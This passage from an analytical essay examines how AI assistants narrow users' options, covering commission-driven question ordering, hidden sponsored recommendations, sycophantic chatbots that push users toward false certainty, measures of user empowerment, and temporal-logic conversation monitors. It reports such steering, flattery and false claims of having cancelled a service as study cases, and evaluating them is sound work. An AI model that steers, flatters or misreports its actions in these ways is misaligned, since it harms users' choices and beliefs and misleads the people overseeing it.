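The bound is a lower limit on what the platform earns from the least convenient user. It doesn't measure harm or predict what happens with typical users, but it does suggest that the power to steer comes from knowing the user's tastes. With 101 items, a platform that doesn't know those tastes may be guaranteed only about 1% of what it could earn with full knowledge, while one that knows them gets all of it with one question. An assistant that remembers months of earlier conversations is much closer to the second platform.

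In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio argues that the result is relevant to demands for full transparency, because a completely predictable algorithm is fragile. But the theorem is about the platform's payoff, so it gives no reason to think that predictable questions would be worse for users.

### Leaving, hiding and not checking

So far, the user has had no option to leave. If the user can leave whenever no group looks as good as an outside alternative, the platform has to be more open about what it has. In the example with four funds, the platform's guarantee falls from 34% to about 26%, and about a quarter of the time it must show a list in which the fund it least wants to sell appears on its own.

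The user is much worse off if the platform can leave items out. When the user knows nothing about the missing items and won't leave, the platform does best by showing only its most profitable item. In the A, B, C, D example, that could be B, which is worth nothing to the user. The platform could not have sold B through any sequence of questions if it had to keep all four items available. Real assistants routinely leave items out, since no answer can mention every restaurant. The platform gains nothing by hiding items if the user can see their average value and go elsewhere for them.

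The example also depends on users judging a group by its average. Someone who hears "A or B" may instead think of the better of the two. That user would compare 10 with 6 and reach A whatever the order of the questions. Real users can also say what they want without being asked. Banchio and colleagues describe their paper as a theoretical exercise and report no experiments with people.

In the model, the user assesses every offer equally well, however many questions came before, but real people may not. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant fitted its answer to what they said. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling the installation in two weeks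 when the deadline was one week. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and they accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%.

Users were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that the questions had covered (60%) than one elsewhere (43%). Carelessness may not fully explain this, because those parts of the answer also matched their preferences better. Still, an assistant's questions can apparently make people feel understood and less inclined to check what comes next as a result.

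### When narrowing is objectionable

Every successful search narrows the user's options, so narrowing can't be wrong in itself. The assistant also has to ask its questions in some order, but that doesn't justify the particular order it used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who bumps a rival for a job out of the door, using the ordinary jostling of passengers as cover. His act isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was unavoidable.

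Philosophers disagree about whether arranging someone's choices counts as manipulation. The political scientist William Riker thought it did, and called it "structuring the world so you can win". Claudia Mills would limit the word to certain ways of changing a person's beliefs or feelings. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, identifying the feature that prompted the complaint often matters more than defining manipulation.

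Manipulation is commonly defined as hidden steering, and hidden steering can work. In experiments by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time with a chatbot and 22.4% with ordinary search, and the vast majority did not notice the promotion. But Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that hiddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient. A guilt trip is manipulative even when its target sees what is happening, and we often fail to notice harmless influences. In the A, B, C, D example, the assistant could announce that it earns a commission on C and is therefore asking about C first. A user who still went by the averages would compare 6 with 5.33 and take C anyway. Disclosure helps only if it leads the user to do something different, such as asking to see all four items.

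The narrowing is hard to reverse. In the model, the user can never return to a rejected group. In a real chat, the user can type "go back to A and B", which makes steering less serious, but a user who settled on C has no reason to do so because the rejected group looked worse. Irreversibility makes bad steering more harmful, but it doesn't by itself make steering bad, and many irreversible choices are fine. For example, a person who compares every flight and then buys a non-refundable ticket has no complaint against the website.

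A conflict of interest is a good reason to test an assistant, but it does not determine whether its questions leave the user worse off. Suppose the platform earns most from A and so asks about A first. The user gets 10, and both sides gain. A badly designed assistant that earns no commission could still ask "A or B, or C or D?" and leave the user 4 worse off. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about incentives. A system may have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, or may influence them without having one.

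**The user does worse than under a baseline policy.** A *baseline policy* is the way of conducting the conversation that an evaluator compares the assistant against. This candidate comes closest to what users care about, but the result depends on which baseline the evaluator chooses. Here is how the question "A or B, or C or D?", which gives the user 6, compares with three baselines.

| Baseline | Average result for the user | "A or B, or C or D?" is |
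|---|---|---|
| No assistant, and the user picks blindly | 5.5 | 0.5 better |
| "This, or something else?", starting with a random item | 8 | 2 worse |
| All four items shown separately | 10 | 4 worse |

Carroll and colleagues warn against using the person's initial state as the baseline, because people change without manipulation, often for the better. They discuss attempts to estimate how a person would have changed without the system. Such estimates work for some purposes, but here they resemble the first row. Under that baseline, almost any steering would be acceptable if the assistant were better than no assistant. The fairer comparison is with an assistant that has the same information and no stake in the outcome. The second row is a simple version of this. The third row may be impractical with thousands of items.

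The baseline test still misses some cases. An assistant might use false warnings about the other items to frighten a user into choosing A. Even though A is the best item, the assistant has wronged the user. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does.

A developer can also fall short of the baseline by accident. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In a later version, the manipulator disregards whether a method of influence reveals any reasons to the person it affects. This account fits software well because it doesn't require the program to have intentions. An algorithm that tries different questions and keeps those that lead to the most sales may steer people badly even though nobody planned it.

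Narrowing a user's choices is objectionable when an assistant with the same information but no stake in the choice would have left the user better off, and the developer either wanted that difference or took too little care to find it. Narrowing by deception or pressure is objectionable whatever the result. Either kind is worse when the steering is hidden or hard to undo, because the user has less chance to correct it.

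### Whether small pushes must add up

An evaluator can count choices among four items. Neutral conduct is harder to define for a companion chatbot, which many people use because they want someone to listen. Suppose its designer wants it to be *arc-neutral*, meaning that it favours no particular emotional outcome for the user, whether recovery, growth or acceptance.

A chatbot cannot be strictly neutral, because it must choose which of the user's remarks to respond to, and saying nothing is also a choice. If for months it responds to remarks about exhaustion and passes over those about small pleasures, it will give the user a bleak picture of their own life without ever offering an opinion. The underlying language model also tends towards supportive, hopeful replies because its training rewarded them. Designing a chatbot to encourage reflection also assumes that reflection is good for people.

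The designer can accept all this and still make the weaker claim that the pushes need not accumulate. If each reply moves the user one step towards hope or gloom with equal probability, regardless of what came before, the user's position follows an unbiased *random walk*. Every step has a direction, but the average position across many users stays at zero. If instead 55% of the replies push towards hope, the average user is 10 steps towards hope after 100 replies and 100 steps after 1,000.

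An evaluator can check for arc-neutrality in this weaker sense. A chatbot fails if, across many conversations, it takes up hopeful remarks more readily than sad ones, or if its memory drops painful events sooner than happy ones. It also fails if it treats a turning point the user describes as more significant than a period when nothing changed, because its record of any life will then become a story of change.

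Arc-neutrality rules out a push that all users share, but individual users can still drift a long way. After 100 unbiased steps, about 37% of users are at least 10 steps from where they began, some in each direction.

A more serious objection is that the steps are not independent, because what users say next depends on what the chatbot has just reflected back. Small pushes with no overall bias can therefore still move a user steadily in one direction. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical example in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true. In each round, the user voices one of them, with a probability equal to their current belief in it, and the chatbot answers with a piece of evidence. The user treats each piece as making the claim it supports 1.5 times as likely relative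 to the other. A fully *sycophantic* chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear, has no preference between the two claims and always supports the one the user has just voiced.

The table compares this chatbot with one that picks a side at random each time. The two right-hand columns, calculated from the model's settings, give the chance that the user becomes 99% certain of the leading claim before becoming 99% certain of the other.

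| Lead of one claim, in pieces of evidence | User's belief in it | Chatbot picks sides at random | Chatbot agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 74% |
| 2 | 69% | 58% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 63% | 97% |

Both chatbots are unbiased at the start. But with the agreeing chatbot, a lead of two pieces of evidence almost determines what the user ends up believing. Over 100 rounds, half of its users become at least 99% certain of the false claim, compared with about 23% of the random chatbot's users.

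Chandra and colleagues also simulated milder versions. A chatbot that agreed in only 10% of rounds and was otherwise impartial still produced more false certainty than one that was always impartial. So did a chatbot that never said anything untrue but selected facts that suited the user. Warning the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

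Always agreeing is itself a bias, as a defender of arc-neutrality could reply, but it will be hard to avoid in a chatbot designed to reflect people's words back to them.

Feedback does not always win. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model a belief that the chatbot reinforces and the user's own scepticism pulls back towards the middle. If $H$ is the logarithm of the odds the user gives the belief, then in the symmetric case

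$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r \sinh H.$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the feedback, which combines how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes being flattered, and $r$ is the strength of the pull back toward 50%. If $a$ is less than $2r$, any belief returns to 50%. If $a$ is greater than $2r$, 50% becomes unstable and the belief settles above or below it. With $r = 0.5$, the threshold is $a = 1$. A user who starts at 60% drifts back to 50% when $a = 0.5$, but climbs to about 90% and stays there when $a = 2$. Because $a$ depends on the user as well as the chatbot, the same chatbot could be harmless for one person and not for another. The numbers in this model and the previous one don't come from measurements of real users' beliefs.

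There is some evidence that drift levels off in language models themselves. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tracked how far three small or older models strayed from a stronger model's behaviour over roughly ten turns. The gap settled at a steady level instead of growing, and reminding the models of their goal lowered it. This is reassuring about runaway drift but less so about neutrality, because a system that settles at a steady distance from its reference has the kind of stable pull the objection describes. The study also measured only models, including some playing customers, and no people.

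Users also influence assistants. In *Model vs. User* (2026), assistants expressed values strongly in their first reply, then became milder, moving towards the user's level. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that real users followed the system's lead in 18.3% of turns. Each side can therefore influence the other, but these findings do not establish how strong the feedback loop is.

Arc-neutrality also needs at least one exception. If a user seems to be at risk of suicide, the chatbot should ask directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, tell them about human help and say that it can't give them what they need. These responses steer the user toward one outcome. Hardly anyone would object, but a general rule that permits this exception and no others is difficult to state. A later owner of the product could add a second exception for users who seem to be drinking too much, and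 a third for users who are thinking of cancelling their subscription, arguing each time that it is for the user's own good. The developer can at least publish the list of exceptions, so that testers can treat any other consistent steering as a fault.

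## Measuring the options a user has left

In the previous section, the user lost the best of four items because of the question "A or B, or C or D?" The loss was easy to see because the example lists every item and its value. In a real conversation nobody has that list, so an evaluator needs a way to measure what the user can still reach. Several measures are possible, and they can rank the same two questions in opposite orders.

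### Four measures on one example

$R(h)$ is the set of options the user has left after history $h$, and $v_i$ is the value of item $i$ to the user. Items A, B, C and D are worth 10, 0, 6 and 6. The table gives four measures at the start, after the user answers "A or B, or C or D?" with "C or D", and after the user answers "A, or something else?" with "A".

| Measure | Formula | Start | "C or D" | "A" |
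|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable outcomes | size of $R(h)$ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Value of the best reachable outcome | $\max_{i \in R(h)} v_i$ | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Share of plausible goals still achievable | sum of $w_g$ over achievable goals $g$ | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Empowerment | $\max_{p(a)} I(a; s')$ | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only the value of the best outcome favours the question that gets the user A.

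The *number of reachable outcomes* needs the least data, only a list of what the user can still get. But any completed choice, even the best one, reduces it to 1. An evaluator therefore has to take the count before the user commits and compare it with the count under a baseline policy. The count also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the outcomes. If C comes in two colours and the evaluator counts them separately, the example starts with five outcomes.

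Calculating the *value of the best reachable outcome* requires knowing the user's values, which even the user may not know yet. The measure also ignores every option except the best one. The economist Amartya Sen compared a person who fasts with one who has no food. Both go hungry, but only the first could have eaten. Likewise, an assistant that removed B, C and D and handed over A would keep the full score of 10 without giving the user a choice.

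For the *share of plausible goals still achievable*, a goal is a set of outcomes that would satisfy the user, and $w_g$ is its weight. The table treats each item as one goal with a weight of a quarter. A developer with records of earlier requests could use them to estimate better weights. If 55% of similar users wanted A, 5% wanted B, and C and D had 20% each, then "C or D" would leave 40% of the weight and A alone would leave 55%. This measure works badly for people with unusual goals, because removing B lowers the share by only five percentage points even though a user who wanted B can no longer get it.

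*Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and later outcomes. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the action $a$ reduces uncertainty about the outcome $s'$:

$$I(a; s') = \sum_{a, s'} p(a)\, p(s' \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions $p(a)$ over the actions. When each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, so it gives the same information as the count. When chance affects the results, empowerment can change while the count stays the same. For example, if a user chooses between two items and the assistant misunderstands one answer in ten and delivers the other item, the user can still reach two outcomes, but empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

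To calculate empowerment, an evaluator needs the probability of every outcome after everything the user might say. Empowerment does not measure whether the user knows which action leads to which outcome. Four unlabelled buttons that each deliver a different item give the user 2 bits of empowerment, even though a user who wants a particular item can only guess which button to press.

### Finding out what is reachable

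All four measures assume that the evaluator knows what the user can reach. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system through its inputs, has a standard way to describe this. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply it to dialogue. The user's prompts $u_0, u_1, \dots$ are the inputs, and a fixed rule turns the model's text at turn $t$ into a measurement $y_t$, such as its length or how formal it is. From an opening $x_0$, the *reachable set* after $t$ turns is

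$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ contains the prompts the user may send.

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the set by sampling. They sort the possible measurements into $N$ bins, run $m$ conversations with prompts drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and record which bins come up. If

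$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sample includes every bin that such prompts reach with probability $p$ or more. For four outcomes and 95% confidence, 86 conversations are enough to find everything that at least 5% of conversations reach. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes 437. The bound holds for any model, however it works inside, but only for the openings, prompts and measurement that the tester chose.

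Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach every level within five turns from at least 90% of the openings, but two could with five examples. In a comparison of models of different sizes, larger ones could reach more levels. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random levels. So an outcome can be reachable through some message even if asking for it doesn't work.

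These sets describe what a user can get from a model. To measure the options the user has left, an evaluator has to adapt them in one of two ways. The first keeps the user's messages as the inputs but measures what the user ends up with, such as the fund they buy. The evaluator should then sample messages that people in that position would plausibly send, because an option is hardly available if only a strange message can recover it.

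The other way swaps the roles, so that the assistant's replies are the inputs and the user's final choice is the output. The reachable set then contains the choices the assistant can steer the user to. In the four-item example, these are A, C and D but not B. If the set is estimated with simulated users, its accuracy depends on how realistically they behave. If they give in more easily than people do, the estimate will overstate the assistant's influence.

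### Power as the ability to attain goals

The unlabelled buttons and the formality experiment have the same problem, that a person may be unable to use an option that exists. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that allows for this. It considers every goal $g$ that a person might have. From situation $s$, the capability $C^g(s)$ is the probability that a person with that goal would attain it, with a discount for delay:

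$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s, \\ 0 & \text{if the process has ended without } g, \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

and Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits. Apart from the discount, the question "A or B, or C or D?" therefore takes the user from 2 bits to 1, the same as with empowerment. The exponent favours reliable options. Two goals that are certain if chosen give 1 bit, while four goals with an even chance each give 0.

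Empowerment assumes the best possible use of every available action, whereas this metric relies on a model of how people with a given goal behave. Suppose the user who chose "C or D" can type "go back to A and B", and the assistant always complies. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because all four options can be reached. But if only 20% of users who wanted A or B would think to send that message, the user's power is $\log_2(1 + 1 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2)$, or 1.06 bits, barely more than the 1 bit they would have with no way back. If 80% would send it, the figure is 1.71 bits.

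The two measures also give different results for long menus. Suppose people sometimes pick the wrong item but are ten times as likely to pick the one they want as any other particular item.

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the wanted item | Empowerment | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 1.00 bits | 0.73 bits |
| 4 | 77% | 2.00 bits | 1.24 bits |
| 9 | 56% | 3.17 bits | 1.47 bits |
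| 20 | 34% | 4.32 bits | 1.25 bits |
| 100 | 9% | 6.64 bits | −0.25 bits |

Power is highest with a menu of nine items, and a menu of 100 gives less power than having no choice (0 bits). An assistant that shortens a long list can therefore increase the user's power, even though it leaves fewer options.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms and leave tests at realistic scale to a follow-up paper. To use it, an evaluator needs a list of possible goals and a model of how users pursue them, and errors in either affect the result. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the system is honest with people. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system maximising human power might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to coordinate badly.

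### Why counting options is not enough

The human power metric depends on how attainable each goal is, but not on which goal it is. Heitzig and Potham adopt this as an axiom, partly because they doubt that an AI can reliably learn what a person wants. The axiom leaves their metric open to an objection that economists had already raised against counting options.

In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions on freedom of choice has to rank option sets by size:

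1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The four-item example shows why the ranking ignores the quality of the options. By the first condition, A alone ties with C alone, so adding D to both makes "A or D" tie with "C or D". Similarly, B alone ties with D alone, so adding A to both makes "A or B" tie with "A or D". Therefore "A or B" offers exactly as much freedom as "C or D", and this would hold even if C and D were both worthless.

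Sen objected that a choice among three options a person thinks terrible can't offer as much freedom as a choice among three they think excellent. The objection matters in practice because a developer can easily inflate a count of options. Adding a worthless item E to "C or D" raises the number of outcomes from 2 to 3 and empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58, but the user is no better off. Near-duplicates have the same effect, so an assistant could score well by offering twelve versions of one insurance policy.

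Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only options that a reasonable person might choose. This excludes E and resembles the share of plausible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar change to their own metric, replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each one. Both approaches require someone to decide which options are reasonable, and a developer who sells C shouldn't make that decision after seeing the results.

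For most tests of assistants, the share of plausible goals is the best of the four measures, provided that the evaluator fixes the goals and weights in advance. Also reporting the value of the best remaining option would show when an assistant keeps many mediocre options open but drops the good one.

### When beliefs and preferences change too

So far the user's values have stayed fixed while the options changed. But suppose the assistant falsely says that A is out of stock. The user could still get A by asking, but has no reason to ask. Or suppose it persuades the user that C is worth 10 and A only 3. After the choice of "C or D", the best remaining option is worth 6 by the user's original values and 10 by the new ones, so by the new values nothing was lost.

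*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) deals with such cases by including the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and beliefs $b_t$ in the state of the system, alongside the outside world $x_t$. All three can change in response to the AI's action $a_t$ and the interaction structure $m_t$, which is how the system presents options and asks for input. The division into "A or B" and "C or D" would belong to $m_t$. Kanwal and Tran separate $m_t$ from $a_t$ because designers and institutions decide the interaction structure, while the trained model chooses the actions.

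One proposal is that when an AI's estimate of someone's preferences is uncertain, conflicted or unstable, it should preserve the person's future options rather than act on its best guess. If an assistant is 60% sure that a user wants C and 40% sure that they want A, ordering C now disappoints the user 40% of the time. Keeping both options open requires asking one more question. The case for waiting weakens as the assistant becomes more certain. Options here include the ability to change one's mind, so an assistant that left every fund available to buy but made the user unwilling to consider more than one would still have reduced the user's options.

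Kanwal and Tran give no formula for preserving options. They do give one for a related limit, on how far an AI may shift preferences compared with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

Here $d$ measures distance. One cap limits $\Delta_\theta$ at each step, and another limits its total over time. The baseline may be minimal intervention, but in education a human tutor may be a fairer comparison. An evaluator can also use a baseline to measure lost options. If a neutral assistant would have left all four items open after one turn and the tested assistant left two, the tested assistant caused a loss of two items.

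Because the formula compares averages, it can miss influence that pushes users in opposite directions. The agreeing chatbot in the previous section drove equal numbers of undecided users to opposite extremes, so the same formula applied to beliefs would show no influence. Comparing the whole distribution of users' beliefs would reveal the influence. The framework is also far from a working test, since nobody observes $\theta_t$ or $b_t$ directly and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent them. They suggest that systems with only brief and limited influence may not need so detailed a model.

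### Whether empowerment can have a precise definition

An evaluator can count the funds on sale without a theory of the mind. But once the state includes the user's beliefs and preferences, the evaluator must decide which changes in them are losses. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, doubts that anyone can do this precisely.

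Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say that Bob manipulated Ahmed because we trace the press back to what Bob wanted. According to Byrnes, we stop there because we intuitively treat a person's wants as having no earlier cause. But wants have causes, including biology, circumstances and what other people say. The better an AI can predict someone's response, the less meaningful it is to say that the choice began with that person. Byrnes adds that we tend to call an influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't.

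Byrnes considers several ways to repair the concept and finds a problem with each:

- Comparing people with how they would have been without the AI also penalises good information, because facts can change what people want.
- An AI that didn't care what its users ended up believing would explain things badly. Teaching something unfamiliar means noticing where the listener is confused and trying again.
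- Relying on human judgement of which influences are good may fail if the AI can gradually shift that judgement.

Byrnes's current guess is that manipulation, empowerment and several related concepts have no precise definition that would help in building safe AI.

Max Harms, who had proposed the comparison with no AI as a stopgap, replied that it should cover only what people value for its own sake. Telling someone that the shop is closed changes their plan but not their values, so the AI may do it. Intense stories about the suffering of pigs might change how much someone cares about pigs, so Harms would have the AI refrain from telling them. Byrnes conceded that the original criticism might be overstated, but saw no way to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI in question. Another drawback of Harms's rule is that some people would be glad to have heard the stories.

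One commenter on the post made a suggestion that is easier to test. An assistant trying to sell option C will adapt its arguments to each person so that everyone ends up with C, whereas good advice leads people with different tastes to different results. A tester could simulate equal numbers of users who want A, B, C and D. The mutual information between wish and result is 2 bits if every user gets what they want, and zero if they all end up with C. This test requires no account of free will. It fails where everyone ought to reach the same answer, such as not to mix bleach with ammonia, so it suits matters of taste better than matters of fact.

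Byrnes's objection is strongest against the plan to give a very capable AI the goal of empowering people, because such an AI could find and exploit any flaw in the definition of empowerment. Evaluators of today's assistants can use a rougher measure, as long as it separates most good conversations from most bad ones. But the objection becomes strong again if the developer then trains the assistant to score well on that measure.

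### What an evaluator can measure now

Some researchers already score assistants on respect for autonomy, which is different from measuring the options a user has left. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, trained four small language models to rate replies for autonomy support, dependency, coercion and supportiveness. Their system writes five candidate replies and sends the one with the best weighted total. Compared with an ordinary fine-tuned model, it lowered the average coercion rating from 2.05 to 1.89 but barely changed autonomy support, which rose from 3.79 to 3.81. In the only human check, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14, but choosing at random would favor the new system in 14 or more pairs 27% of the time.

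Such ratings also depend on a reply's wording. "It's entirely up to you whether you take C or D" sounds respectful of autonomy even if options A and B have disappeared.

In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that people who get help from an AI should still be able to choose, refuse, correct and recover. An evaluator can check for much of this without estimating anyone's preferences.

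The simplest method is to ask users to list the options they are considering before and after the conversation. Suppose a user with savings starts with four: repay the mortgage, keep the cash, buy Fund A or buy Fund B. After an hour's conversation, the list is Fund A and Fund C. Comparing the lists is more informative than counting the options, because it shows that one survived, three disappeared and one is new. The evaluator should ask the user why each of the three disappeared. "The mortgage has a penalty for early repayment" is a good reason if it's true, but "we never got back to it" suggests that the conversation narrowed the choice without the user deciding anything.

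Asking users to list their options can itself change what they consider. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. To measure this effect, an evaluator can add a second group of users who list their options only at the end. People also forget options or lose interest in them without using an assistant, so the evaluator needs a comparison group that spends the time doing something else.

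Testers can use transcripts to check whether rejected options ever return. A simulated user can turn down A because it takes three weeks to arrive, then mention a few turns later that the deadline has moved by a month. A good assistant would bring A up again. In other runs, the simulated user asks to go back, and the tester records whether the assistant describes A as fully as before or steers the user back to C. The proportion of real users who ask to go back is also useful to record, because it indicates how much being able to do so matters in practice. Testers should note whether the user or the assistant reopened the option, because an assistant that keeps mentioning a subscription the user has declined is only trying to wear the user down.

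A tester can measure how easy it is to leave or undo a decision. The simulated user says "I want to stop" or "please cancel that" at a random point, and the tester counts the messages until the assistant does it, then compares that count with the number of messages it took to commit. If opening an account takes three messages and closing it takes nine, leaving is three times as hard as joining by this measure. The tester should check that the account really is closed, because an assistant may say it has cancelled something when it hasn't.

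Some delay before an irreversible step is in the user's interest, and Heitzig and Potham's model can be used to make a rough estimate of how much. Suppose a user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each extra step reduces the value by 1%, and a failed confirmation returns the user to the original choice. The user's capability to get what they want is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks for two. If the user errs only 1% of the time, it is best not to ask. By this standard, one "Are you sure?" before a large transfer is reasonable, but four before a cancellation are hard to justify as protection against mistakes.

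## Writing down a requirement on a whole conversation

Suppose a developer gives the savings adviser the requirement "the user hears of an alternative before committing money". Most people could tell from a transcript whether the adviser met it. For a program to check it, someone must first decide what counts as an alternative and as committing, and whether "before" allows both to happen in the same turn.

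There are three main ways to write down a requirement on a whole conversation. A formula in *temporal logic* restricts the order of events, a *safe set* restricts the values a changing state may take, and a *running total* limits how much of something may build up. All three use labels or numbers that somebody must first extract from the text.

### From a sentence to labelled turns

The developer begins by choosing facts that are true or false at each turn $t$. This requirement needs two:

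- $a_t$: the adviser's reply names another product the user could buy instead.
- $c_t$: the user's message instructs the adviser to move money.

How borderline cases are classified depends on the exact wording of the definitions. "There are other funds too" leaves $a_t$ false because it doesn't name a fund, and "I'm leaning towards Fund A" leaves $c_t$ false. Advice to repay the mortgage first also leaves $a_t$ false because a repayment isn't a product, so the developer may want to widen the definition of $a_t$.

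A *labeller*, which can be a person, a keyword rule or a language model, then assigns the facts. It often needs the earlier conversation, because "Yes, do it" commits money only if the previous reply offered to move some. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) therefore defines the labeller as a function of the whole conversation so far.

The facts should only describe what happened, so that the formula determines whether the conversation was safe. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for conversations with hostile users and excluded any fact equivalent to "this reply is unsafe". A formula that used such a fact would only restate the labeller's opinion.

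### A formula and its monitor

*Linear temporal logic* adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Here $p$ and $q$ stand for any facts.

| Formula | True at a turn if |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}p$ | $p$ holds at the next turn |
| $\mathbf{F}p$ | $p$ holds at this turn or some later one |
| $\mathbf{G}p$ | $p$ holds at this turn and every later one |
| $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ | $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds at every turn until then |
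| $\mathbf{Y}p$ | $p$ held at the previous turn |
| $\mathbf{O}p$ | $p$ holds at this turn or held at some earlier one |

The requirement becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(c \rightarrow \mathbf{Y}\,\mathbf{O}\,a).$$

At every turn, if the user commits money, the adviser must have named an alternative by the previous turn. The requirement needs the $\mathbf{Y}$ because a turn starts with the user's message, so an alternative named in the reply to "go ahead" comes too late.

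A compiler can turn this formula into a *finite-state monitor*, a program that stores only which of a few states it is in. This one needs three states and starts in *waiting*. From there, it moves to *broken* if the user commits, and to *heard* if the user doesn't commit and the adviser names an alternative. It never leaves *broken* or *heard*. Here is a run on six turns.

| Turn | User | Adviser | $a$ | $c$ | State afterwards |
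|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks about Fund A's fees | states them | no | no | waiting |
| 2 | asks about its past returns | states them | no | no | waiting |
| 3 | asks how to open an account | explains | no | no | waiting |
| 4 | says to put in 10,000 dollars | does so, and adds that Fund B is cheaper | yes | yes | broken |
| 5 | asks about Fund B | describes it | yes | no | broken |
| 6 | says to move the money to Fund B | does so | no | yes | broken |

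Without the $\mathbf{Y}$, the conversation would have passed at turn 4. If the adviser had mentioned Fund B at turn 3, the monitor would have moved to "heard" and the commitment at turn 4 would have been allowed.

The three states match the verdicts that *Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, defines for unfinished runs. The verdict is true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. The "waiting" state is inconclusive. If the conversation ends in that state, the user never committed, so the requirement holds. But if the requirement is "the adviser eventually explains the fees", a conversation that ends with an inconclusive verdict has failed. The evaluator therefore has to specify, for each formula, whether a conversation that ends with an inconclusive verdict passes.

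This formula has a loophole. One mention of Fund B at turn 2 satisfies it for every later commitment, including an insurance policy at turn 40. The developer could close the loophole by using a separate pair of facts for each kind of product.

TemporalGuard, which Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented in July 2026, enforces rules on conversations using only past-time operators, such as $\mathbf{Y}$ and $\mathbf{O}$. A past-time formula has a definite value at every turn, so a guardrail can use it to decide whether to release a reply without waiting for later turns. The value is also easy to update. $\mathbf{O}a$ is true now if $a$ is true now or $\mathbf{O}a$ was true a turn ago, so the guardrail only has to store one bit. This kind of true-or-false logic can't add up numbers, though. A developer can still forbid a third mention of a subscription with $\neg\mathbf{F}(p \wedge \mathbf{XF}(p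 \wedge \mathbf{XF}p))$, but a limit on a dollar total would need a separate case for every way of reaching it.

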